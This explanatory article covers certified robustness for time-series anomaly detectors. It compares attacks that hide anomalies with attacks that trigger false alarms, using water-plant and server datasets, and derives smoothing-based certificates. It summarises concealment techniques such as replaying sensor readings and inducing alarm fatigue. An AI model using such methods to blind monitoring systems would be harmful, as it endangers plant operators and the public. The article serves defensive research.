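# Certified robustness of time-series anomaly detection: what the guarantees protect against hidden anomalies and false alarms

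## What does a time-series anomaly detector decide, and what would a certificate for it say?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a water tank's level every second or a server's processor load every minute. A time-series anomaly detector automatically searches this record for stretches that depart from normal behaviour. Hospitals, banks, mobile networks and satellite operators use such detectors to notice faults and intrusions early. However, anyone who can tamper with the measurements can also hide anomalies or trigger false alarms. Research on certified robustness tries to limit this by computing, for a given stretch of data, a size of change below which the detector's decision provably cannot flip.

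### From measurements to an alarm

Two public datasets illustrate what a detector has to deal with. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which comes from the servers of a large internet company. In it, 28 machines each report 38 metrics, such as processor load, memory use, disk activity and network traffic, once a minute for about five weeks. The first half of each machine's record holds normal behaviour, from which a detector can learn. The second halves contain 327 anomalies in total, lasting from two minutes to 3,161 minutes (a little over two days). The other dataset comes from a scaled-down, six-stage water treatment plant in Singapore. The research centre iTrust's page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists eleven days of readings from 51 sensors and actuators, with seven days of normal running followed by four days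 during which the researchers launched 41 attacks.

Each measured quantity is a channel. The detector slides a window, meaning a fixed-length stretch of consecutive measurements on one or more channels, along the record and judges one window at a time. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, who built the first certificate for distortions in time, use windows of 50 time steps. On the server data such a window is a block of 50 × 38 = 1,900 numbers. The detector turns this block, x, into a single number, the anomaly score f(x), and compares it with a threshold γ:

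d(x) = 1 (alarm) if f(x) > γ, and d(x) = 0 (no alarm) if f(x) ≤ γ.

Most of a detector's work is computing the score. A forecasting detector predicts the next readings from earlier ones and uses its prediction error as the score. A reconstruction detector passes the window through a model trained to reproduce normal data and scores the difference between the model's input and output. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), the vast majority of deep-learning detectors work by reconstruction. A third family, which includes DeepSVDDTS, one of the three detectors that Liu and colleagues test, condenses the window into a short list of numbers and measures how far that list lies from a learned centre of the normal data. All three families assume that a model fitted to normal data will do badly on anything else.

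The threshold determines how many alarms operators get. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data. A detector that judges one window a minute would then raise about 72 false alarms a day, even if the new data looked just like the training data. Alves and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to the most extreme training scores and aim for a tail probability of one in 10,000, or about one false alarm a week at the same pace. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026), by Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues at IBM, rescales forecast errors so that the threshold is the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. Most of the papers screened for *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep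 Learning* (2026) keep the threshold constant, and Liu and colleagues also treat the threshold γ as fixed when they certify a decision.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

An alarm on an anomalous window is a true positive (TP), and an alarm on a normal window is a false positive (FP). Silence on an anomalous window is a false negative (FN), and silence on a normal one is a true negative (TN). Three ratios summarise the counts:

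- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalies that raise an alarm;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.

Accuracy is of little use here because anomalies are rare. About 4% of the test minutes in the server data are anomalous, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 96% of the time.

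An attacker can spoil these counts from either side. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the data of a real anomaly so that no alarm sounds. In an availability attack, the attacker alters normal data so that an alarm does sound. The F1-score alone does not separate the two. Take an invented case of 1,000 windows, 40 of them anomalous:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
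| No attack | 30 | 10 | 20 | 940 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Attacker hides 10 detected anomalies | 20 | 20 | 20 | 940 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attacker causes 30 more false alarms | 30 | 10 | 50 | 910 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Both attacks lower F1 to 0.50. After the first, the detector misses half of the anomalies. After the second, it catches as many anomalies as before, but five out of eight alarms are false.

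Published F1-scores also depend on point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous segment as detected if any point in it is flagged. In the server data, a single alarm can therefore count as 3,161 true positives. Alves and colleagues warn that point adjustment inflates recall and F1, and Liu and colleagues use it in the F1-scores they report.

### Who can alter the data, and by how much

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals here are the two attacks above.

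Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe how an attacker could tamper with sensor readings in a water system. Local controllers collect the readings and send them to a central supervisory computer, which feeds the detector. Many of the devices are decades old and do not support authentication or encryption, so an attacker with access to the network can rewrite readings on the way. Such an evasion attack can hide real physical damage, such as an overflowing tank, by falsifying the reported water level. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, likewise assume that the attacker has compromised a sensor or the link that carries its data.

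A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and threshold. Tariq and colleagues consider this impractical for systems behind firewalls, so they test attackers with and without such knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker anyway, because nobody should count on keeping a defence's design secret. They also point out that a defence effective against an attacker who knows everything is effective against one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Liu and colleagues also assume a white-box attacker, and give it unlimited computing power.

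The remaining part is the attack budget, the largest change the attacker can make, measured in a stated distance. A common choice is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding readings in two windows. Liu and colleagues prefer dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for shifts and stretches in time. Tariq and colleagues cap the change to each reading at 0.1, after scaling the data to a standard deviation of one. Budgets in different distances are hard to compare by eye. For example, a change of 0.1 to each of the 1,900 readings in a server window adds up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √1,900, or about 4.4. Erba and colleagues limit how many sensors the attacker can rewrite rather than the size of the change, which fits the case of an attacker who has taken over one controller and everything attached to it. Any budget is an assumption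 about the attacker that a proof about the detector cannot confirm.

### Tested defences and certificates

A detector trained to resist tampering may still fail against a new attack, even if it has withstood every attack in the literature. Carlini and colleagues note that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences relied on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Random testing provides even weaker evidence, because attackers do not pick inputs at random and rare failures are easy to miss. A system that fails on one input in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million random trials.

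Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which each defence answers a particular attack until someone finds a way round it. A certificate rules out a whole family of changes at once, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a window x and a decision rule d, it is a proof of the statement

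for all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r, d(x′) = d(x).

The certified radius of that window is the distance r up to which the proof holds. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that certificates are sound but not complete. If the proof succeeds, no change within r can flip the decision, but the decision may still be stable if the proof method is too weak to show it. A system that needs a certificate of a certain size must abstain when it cannot get one, and another rule must then determine whether to raise an alarm. Certificates for neural-network detectors usually come from randomized smoothing, which uses many noisy copies of the window, so they hold with a stated high probability rather than with certainty.

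The certificate compares one decision with another, not with the true state of the plant. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Similarly, a detector with an impossibly high threshold would have an enormous certified radius on every window but would never report an anomaly.

### A detector small enough to check by hand

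Suppose a tank's level normally stays at 50 centimetres, and a detector scores windows of four level readings. The normal profile is c = (50, 50, 50, 50). The score of a window x is its ℓ2 distance from this profile, f(x) = ‖x − c‖, and the threshold is 3.

The window (50, 53, 54, 50) has a score of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the detector raises an alarm. The window (50, 50, 51, 50) has a score of 1, and the detector stays silent. Now an attacker replaces a window x with another window x′ at distance δ from it. By the triangle inequality, the score cannot move by more than δ:

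f(x) − δ ≤ f(x′) ≤ f(x) + δ.

For the anomalous window the new score is at least 5 − δ, which stays above 3 as long as δ is less than 2. For the normal window it is at most 1 + δ, which does not exceed 3 as long as δ is no more than 2. Each window therefore has a certified radius of 2. The anomalous window's radius protects against evasion, and the normal window's radius protects against a false alarm. (At a distance of exactly 2 an evasion can just succeed, since a score of exactly 3 raises no alarm. The guarantee for the anomalous window covers every change smaller than that.)

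Neither radius could be larger. The attacker can hide the anomaly by shrinking each deviation from 50 by two fifths and sending (50, 51.8, 52.4, 50). The score is then √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3, which raises no alarm, and the distance from the true readings is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. The attacker can cause a false alarm by raising the third reading of the normal window from 51 to 53.01, a change of 2.01.

For this detector, the certified radius is always the gap between the score and the threshold. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce the anomalous window's radius to 1 and increase the normal window's to 3, giving more protection against false alarms but less against evasion. With the threshold at 3, an anomalous window at distance 20 has a radius of 17, but no normal window can have a radius above 3, because a distance cannot be negative.

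Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to neural networks in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They constrain a network so that its output never changes by more than its input does, so the same double inequality holds. They conclude that an attacker who can make only small changes to the input can hide only anomalies that were already close to normal. Conventional networks don't have this constraint. On five toy datasets of two-dimensional points, they measured conventional networks whose output changed between 27 and 1,421 times as fast as the input at the steepest training point. If the score in the tank example could change 27 times as fast as the readings, the same reasoning would guarantee a radius of about 0.07 instead of 2.

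A certificate can be sound even when the detector's decision is wrong. In the tank example, a slow leak that lowers all four readings to 49.5 gives a score of exactly 1. The detector misses the leak, and its decision not to raise an alarm has a certified radius of 2.

Tampering can produce the same result, because the defender never sees the original window and has to compute the certificate on the window it receives. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that for this to be safe, the certified region around the received window must contain the original. If the attacker's budget is within the certified radius, the original would have led to the same decision. But an attacker with a budget of 3.5 can turn the anomalous window into (50, 50.9, 51.2, 50), which has a score of 1.5 and a certified radius of 1.5. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover the true readings, which are 3.5 away.

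## How do attacks that hide anomalies differ from attacks that trigger false alarms?

Evasion attacks lower an anomaly score, while availability attacks raise it. In a working plant, they differ in much more than direction, starting with the attacker's goal.

An attacker who hides an anomaly is usually also causing it, for example by overfilling a tank or wearing out a pump, and falsifies the readings to delay detection. An attacker who triggers false alarms does damage through the alarms themselves. Engineers inspect healthy equipment or shut it down, and after enough false alarms they take alarms less seriously.

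### Where the terms come from

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as its example. One axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack makes the detector classify an intrusion as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable and the administrator may have to switch it off. The other two axes are whether the attacker can influence the training data or only probe and deceive a finished detector, and how narrow the target is, from one particular intrusion to any intrusion.

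Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied availability attacks more closely to false alarms, writing that they "cause denial of service, usually via false positives". Their example is an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and block them. They also observed that run-time availability attacks on learning systems were not common, and suspected that an attacker who wants to deny a service but cannot influence the training has easier ways to do it.

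That objection is still partly valid, because an attacker who can rewrite a sensor's readings can often cut them off altogether. But operators can see that a feed has stopped, whereas a false alarm looks like a fault in the plant and may lead them to shut it down.

The current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Vassilev (2025) presents in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the same words somewhat differently. According to an OECD summary, it classifies attackers' goals as violations of availability, integrity or privacy. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev describes an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. By those definitions, a single forced false alarm violates integrity, because the output is wrong but the model still works. NIST also uses "evasion"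 more broadly. In a news item on an earlier edition, it applies the word to road markings that mislead a driverless car, even though they hide nothing from it. Elsewhere, "availability attack" can also mean poisoning a system's training data, which matters for detectors that keep learning, or exhausting its computing power.

### What the attacker must control

To hide a fault, an attacker has to mask its effects in every sensor and time window where they show. A burst pipe, for example, can change the pressure, the flow and the level of a nearby tank until someone repairs it. To hide the longest anomaly in the server data, an attacker would have to keep the score at or below the threshold in every window for more than two days, whereas causing a false alarm only requires pushing the score above the threshold in one window.

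Erba and colleagues measured how much control an attacker needs to hide an anomaly. They attacked detectors for a simulated water distribution network with 43 variables and for WADI, a real test installation in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors. Without concealment, a reconstruction detector had a recall of 0.60 on the simulated network and 0.68 on WADI. They altered only the anomalous data and measured only recall, so their results cover hidden anomalies but not false alarms.

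Their simplest attack replays readings from an earlier, uneventful day and requires no knowledge of the detector. When the attacker controlled every channel, replay cut recall to 0 on the simulated network and to 0.07 on WADI. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replaying only some channels raised more alarms than leaving the readings alone, and recall fell only once the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 variables. The extra alarms arise because the detector has learned how tank level and pump flow go together, and a replayed tank level does not match the current pump flow. The choice of channels also mattered, since replaying only the sensors attached to one controller lowered recall on the same network to 0.36.

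An attacker who knows the detector can hide more anomalies while controlling fewer sensors. On WADI, such an attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by controlling 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who had only listened to normal traffic and did not know the detector's design cut it to 0.31 while controlling all of them. In a live trial at the installation, the detector detected four of five unconcealed staged manipulations. It detected none when the researchers simulated concealment.

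Partial replay shows that a clumsy attempt to hide a fault can easily trigger an alarm. The detector checks many relationships between channels at once. An attacker hiding a fault must keep all of them plausible, or at least keep the total error low, whereas one who wants an alarm may only have to break one relationship badly enough.

The two attackers also differ in how freely they can practise. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to stay hidden cannot experiment on the live detector, because a failed attempt may raise the alarm. When an attacker who wants false alarms fails, no alarm is raised, so nobody investigates and the attacker can try again.

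Evasion can also exploit the length of the detector's window. Barreno and colleagues describe an early case, from 2002, in which researchers rewrote computer intrusions so that the shortest unusual sequence of system calls was longer than the window, and each window looked normal on its own. Other attacks stretch or delay readings instead of changing their values, so the attacker's budget has to be measured differently.

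### What the operators see

Suppose that one window in 1,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 90% of the anomalous windows and raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal ones. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 are anomalous and the detector catches 90. It also raises 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. With π for the share of windows that are anomalous, d for the detection rate and a for the false-alarm rate, the formula is

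share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

Normal windows outnumber anomalous ones so heavily that a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds far more false alarms than there are real ones. If an attacker pushes the rate from 1% to 5%, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. The table compares this with an evasion attack that hides half of the anomalous windows the detector would have caught. At one window a minute, the 100,000 windows cover about 69 days.

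| | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed anomalous windows | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8.3% | 15.7 |
| Half of the detected anomalies hidden | 45 | 999 | 55 | 4.3% | 15.0 |
| False-alarm rate raised to 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% | 73.2 |

Under the evasion attack, operators get 15.0 alarms a day instead of 15.7, a difference that would be lost in normal variation, and the alarm log doesn't record the 45 additional misses. They find out about the misses when the damage shows in some other way, such as when the tank overflows. Operators notice the false alarms within a day, although they may take much longer to work out that somebody is causing them. Barreno and colleagues observed more generally that users who notice a learning system failing may lose confidence and abandon it, but that the risks can be even greater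 if they don't notice.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic even without an attacker. Before their live trial, Erba and colleagues ran the detector for seven hours in which nothing was wrong. It raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, which together covered about 5% of that time.

If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, the attack in the last row of the table increases the work from about four hours a day to more than eighteen, which few control rooms could sustain. When nearly every alarm is false, people tend to respond late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. An attacker who has caused alarm fatigue no longer needs to hide the real fault. The detector will report it among some 70 other alarms that day, and quite possibly nobody will check it. A false-alarm attack can therefore leave a real fault unattended, just as an evasion attack can.

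How many false alarms this takes is a matter of judgement, because the studies of attacks on detectors did not measure how people respond. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make evasion easier, as it did in the tank example.

Wearing people down takes many false alarms. In the example, the attacker has to push about 4,000 normal windows over the threshold, or 58 a day, while the evasion attacker hid only 45 windows. A single false alarm may be enough if it triggers an automatic response. Barreno and colleagues imagine a system that blocks any computer that seems to be the source of an intrusion. An attacker could then cut off a legitimate computer by faking an intrusion from it. A certified detector gives the attacker another way to attack, which is to aim for windows on which the detector has to abstain.

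### Experiments with both goals

Two studies from the early 2020s tried both to hide anomalies and to trigger false alarms. The detectors they used were among the strongest or best known at the time, and newer ones may behave differently.

Tariq and colleagues tested three detectors. MSCRED is a reconstruction detector, MTAD-GAT models the links between channels as a graph, and CLMPPCA is a forecasting detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute used to monitor a satellite. When each reading could change by at most 0.1, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector cut MSCRED's F1-score from 0.89 to 0.49 on synthetic data and MTAD-GAT's from 0.999 to 0.665 on the server data. An attacker without that knowledge, using a simpler stand-in model to work out the changes, still lowered the scores to 0.66 and 0.75. On the satellite data, the strongest attack multiplied CLMPPCA's prediction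 error by 5 to 42, depending on the subsystem.

Most of this damage probably consists of false alarms. The attacks change the input to increase the detector's error, which raises the anomaly score. This can push a normal window over the threshold. It tends to push an anomalous window even further above the threshold, whereas hiding the anomaly would require lowering its score.

The published results, however, do not make clear how many of the errors were missed anomalies and how many were false alarms. Tariq and colleagues write that MSCRED flagged everything as anomalous under attack. That would mean it missed no anomalies and had a recall of 1, but they report a recall of 0.50. For MTAD-GAT on data from a Mars rover, they describe a large number of false positives in the main text, but fewer alarms and more missed anomalies in an appendix. F1 clearly fell, but this is weak evidence about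 whether attacks can hide anomalies.

After Tariq and colleagues reported the weakness, CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attacks on the detector deployed for the satellite. When the paper appeared, the detector was offline while they looked for a defence. The demonstration alone had led operators to switch off their own detector, an outcome Barreno and colleagues had described in 2006.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used different attacks to trigger false alarms and to hide anomalies. Their detector forecasts the readings of a water system and adds up its forecast errors over time. They tested it on the SWaT treatment plant and on WADI. The attacker is an insider who knows the detector completely and can change data on its way from the sensors, valves and pumps to the controllers. The attacker widens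 the gap between forecast and reading during normal operation to trigger false alarms, and narrows it during a physical attack to hide the anomaly. The attacker changed sensor readings by 1% or 10%, and in some tests also falsified the reported states of valves and pumps.

| Data altered | SWaT: precision | SWaT: recall | SWaT: accuracy | WADI: precision | WADI: recall | WADI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
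| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 71% |
| Sensors by 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 53% |
| Sensors by 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 49% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Sensors by 1%, plus valves and pumps | 0.52 | 0.50 | 52% | 0.34 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 0.12 | 0.84 | 29% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 32% |

Jia and colleagues do not report separate results for hiding anomalies and triggering false alarms, but precision and recall give a fair idea of each. On SWaT, changing the sensor readings by 1% made the detector miss more attacks and raise more false alarms. With the largest changes, recall returned almost to its original level, but precision fell to 0.12. On WADI, recall rose well above its original level when the attacker falsified valve and pump states. Jia and colleagues explain that a detector easily notices these false states. The attacker with the most freedom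 to alter the data thus hid very little and caused many false alarms. These results are only roughly comparable with one another, because the researchers relabelled which moments counted as attacks each time they altered the data.

Plants usually have simpler safeguards as well. SWaT's controllers can check fixed rules, such as one requiring a certain valve to be open 12 seconds after the water in a tank drops to a given level. These rules caught 88% of the attacks, and accuracy recovered to 86%. When the attacker also chose valve and pump states that satisfied the rules, accuracy fell to 40%.

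A broken rule raises an alarm, so an attacker hiding an anomaly needs to satisfy the rules, while one seeking a false alarm does not. Adding a second safeguard that can raise an alarm by itself therefore makes anomalies harder to hide, but it also gives attackers another way to trigger a false alarm.

Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise altered data. On SWaT, a neural network trained on sensor changes of 10% recognised new examples of the same size almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on changes of 1%. Training on the smaller changes carried over to the larger ones much better, but the defender still has to guess which changes an attacker will make.

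### Training a detector to resist false alarms

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train the detector together with a second neural network that plays the attacker. For a normal window X, the second network produces a mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each time step. The altered window is

X̃ = M × X + (1 − M) × B,

where B holds each channel's average over the window. Where the mask is 1, the reading stays as it was, and where it is 0, the average replaces it. The second network learns to pick the few time steps whose replacement raises the anomaly score most. The detector learns to make

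f(X) + γ f(X̃)

as small as possible, where f is the anomaly score and γ sets how much stability counts. The two networks take turns at learning. Once training is over, the detector works alone.

This training defends against false alarms, because it uses only normal windows and only changes that raise the detector's score. Nothing in the objective keeps an anomalous window's score high when an attacker tries to lower it. A detector that gave every window a score of zero would minimise the objective, since a reconstruction error cannot be negative, but it would never report an anomaly.

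The training did not make the detector insensitive to anomalies. ARTA ranked first or joint first on seven of ten public datasets, using a score that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Without the second network, its score on one dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.11. These tests used data that nobody had tampered with, so they cannot show whether an attacker could hide an anomaly from ARTA.

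Hojjati and Armanfard tested ARTA's robustness with random noise. They replaced 1% to 20% of the values with extreme ones, or added noise that drifts over time, and ARTA's performance declined more slowly than that of three other detectors. That is useful against failing sensors, but an attacker would choose the changes deliberately. The published formulas are also puzzling, because the penalty that should limit the second network to a few time steps applies to M, which marks the readings that stay. As printed, the penalty encourages the network to replace more of the window.

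Hojjati and Armanfard also prove a bound on the score, by much the same reasoning as in the tank example. Suppose that the score changes by at most L times the sum of the absolute changes to the readings, and that the attacker changes each reading by at most ε. For a fixed mask, the score of the masked window then moves by at most

L × ε × (the sum of the mask's values),

where L also absorbs the number of channels. They say that this does not amount to a global robustness guarantee. In normal use there is no mask, so every time step counts in full and the sum for a window of 50 steps is 50, the largest it can be. To get a certificate from the bound, a defender would need a proven value of L for the trained detector, and the bound would have to be smaller than the gap between the window's score and the threshold.

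## How can an anomaly score be certified?

Unlike the tank detector, a trained neural network has no built-in limit on how fast its score can change, and calculating one is usually hard. Engineers can build the network so that its score cannot change quickly, or they can calculate the range of scores that a range of inputs could produce. They can also use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and certifies the overall result. Randomized smoothing works with almost any detector, and Liu and colleagues use it for theirs.

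### Voting over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that much of the later work builds on. They tested it on image classifiers, but the two-class version of their theorem fits a detector that chooses between alarm and no alarm.

The defender takes a window x, adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, runs the detector, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed detector returns whichever decision comes up more often. Let q be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning decision. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

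R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

can flip the smoothed decision. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the curve. With σ = 0.5 and 95% of the copies in agreement, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82.

To see why, suppose that an attacker shifts the window by δ. The noisy copies used to scatter around x and now scatter around x + δ. The defender knows only that the region where the detector gives the winning decision caught a share q of the original cloud of copies. The question is how little of the shifted cloud that region could catch. The worst possible region consists of the points that lose the most probability when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, the probability density at a point z changes by the factor

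exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This factor depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) Only one direction now matters, even if the window has 1,900 readings. In that direction, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations ahead of the original centre, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. The winning decision keeps at least a share

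Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the votes, which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(q). Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the answer is the same whichever way the attacker pushes.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the detector might have such a flat boundary. Most detectors don't, so the smoothed decision is often more stable than the certificate shows. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, the vote share changes at most 1/σ times as fast as the readings, so the noise provides the limit that the network lacked in the tank example. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed detector. A tiny change may still flip the decision of the original detector, run once on the clean window.

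In practice the defender has to estimate q. Cohen and colleagues guess the winning decision from a small batch of copies (100 in their experiments), then use a larger, fresh batch to compute a lower confidence bound on its share. If 950 out of 1,000 copies raise an alarm, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.925, which reduces the radius from 0.82 to 0.72. If the bound is one half or lower, the procedure abstains. An attacker can cause an abstention by moving a window to a point where the votes split almost evenly.

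### Averaging the scores

A vote discards how high the scores were. Averaging the scores of the noisy copies uses that information, but certifying the average, g(x), works badly. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Detection as Regression*. They wanted to certify the boxes that a vision system draws around objects, and the positions of these boxes, like anomaly scores, are numbers rather than classes.

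If the original score always lies between l and u, the average after an attack of size ‖δ‖ satisfies

g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)) + ‖δ‖/σ),

and the same formula with a minus sign before ‖δ‖/σ gives the lower bound.

Suppose that scores range from 0 to 100, the average over the noisy copies is 1, and the attacker can make a change of size σ. As a fraction of the range, the average is 0.01, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Adding 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is about 0.092, so the average is guaranteed only to stay below about 9.2. With a threshold of 3, the defender cannot certify the window as normal, even if every copy scored almost exactly 1.

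The bound is so weak because an average of 1 could also come from 99% of the copies scoring 0 and 1% scoring 100. If the high-scoring copies all lie in the direction of the attack, a shift of σ raises their share from 1% to 9.2%. The average alone cannot rule this out. A wider range of scores weakens the bound further. With scores from 0 to 10,000, the same calculation gives a bound of about 33. Reconstruction errors have no upper limit, so their average has no guarantee against false alarms.

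A defender could lower the bound by capping the scores. A cap of 10 lowers it to 3.9, and a cap of 5 lowers it to 2.8, which would be enough to certify the window. Replacing each score with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise turns the method back into a vote.

### Percentiles of the noisy scores

Chiang and colleagues report a percentile of the noisy scores instead of their average. The percentile-smoothed score is

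h_p(x) = sup{u : P[f(x + η) ≤ u] ≤ p},

where η is the noise and sup stands for the largest such value (strictly, the least upper bound). In plain words, a share p of the noisy copies score no more than h_p(x), and p = 0.5 gives the median. The median is hard to distort. If 999 copies score 1 and one copy scores 10,000, the average is 11 but the median is still 1.

For every window x′ within an ℓ2 distance r of x, the percentile-smoothed score lies between two other percentiles of the noisy scores at x:

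h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x′) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

The proof treats each noisy copy as a yes-or-no vote on whether its score is at most y, where y is the upper percentile h_b(x). At least a share b of the copies around x vote yes. By the half-space argument, an attack of size r cannot reduce this share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ), which equals p. At least a share p of the copies around x′ therefore score y or less, so the attacked score h_p(x′) cannot exceed y. The lower bound follows in the same way.

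Liu and colleagues apply this to anomaly detection by comparing h_p(x) with the threshold γ. A no-alarm decision holds if the upper percentile, h_b(x), is at or below γ, which protects against availability attacks. An alarm holds if the lower percentile, h_a(x), is above γ, which protects against evasion. With their default settings of σ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires comparing γ with the 84th percentile of the noisy scores for a window that raised no alarm, or the 16th percentile for a window that did.

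| Radius to certify | An alarm holds if this percentile is above γ | No alarm holds if this percentile is at or below γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.00 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 1.23 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

With p at 0.5 the two sides mirror each other, and any other p makes one decision easier to certify and the other harder.

For a fixed threshold γ, percentile smoothing gives the same result as a vote on whether the score is above γ. The median is at or below γ when at least half of the copies score γ or less. If a share q of the copies scores γ or less, the largest radius that passes the percentile test is σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)). At p = 0.5 this is σΦ⁻¹(q), the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived. So a defender who needs only a yes-or-no decision gains no radius from using percentiles. Percentiles do provide a bound on the score itself, and operators who later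 move the threshold can recompute the radii from the stored scores without running the detector again.

The radius therefore does not depend on how far the scores are from the threshold γ. A window whose noisy copies all score just above γ gets the same radius as one whose copies all score ten times γ.

### How many copies it takes

Nobody can compute the percentiles of a neural network's noisy scores exactly. The defender runs the detector on n noisy copies and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ. For a no-alarm decision, the defender needs a score Kₖ that is very probably at least as high as the true upper percentile h_b(x). This fails only if k or more of the copies score below that percentile. Each copy does so with probability b (or slightly less if many scores are tied), so the chance of success is at least

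Σ C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

The defender picks the smallest k for which this probability is at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted probability of error, and checks that Kₖ is at or below the threshold γ. With n = 1,000, α = 0.001 and b = 0.841, k is about 877, so the 877th lowest score has to be at or below the threshold, rather than the 841st. To certify an alarm, the defender counts down from the highest score.

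The highest score, Kₙ, is the most cautious choice available. It falls short of the true percentile only if all n copies score below that percentile, which happens with probability bⁿ. The defender therefore needs bⁿ ≤ α, or

b ≤ α^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is about 0.993, and no higher percentile has a valid bound. At p = 0.5 this limits the radius to Φ⁻¹(0.993) × σ, or about 2.46σ. With σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.23, however clear-cut the decision is. Cohen and colleagues derived the same ceiling for votes, R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). It rises very slowly with the number of copies:

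| Noisy copies (α = 0.001) | Highest percentile with a valid bound | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
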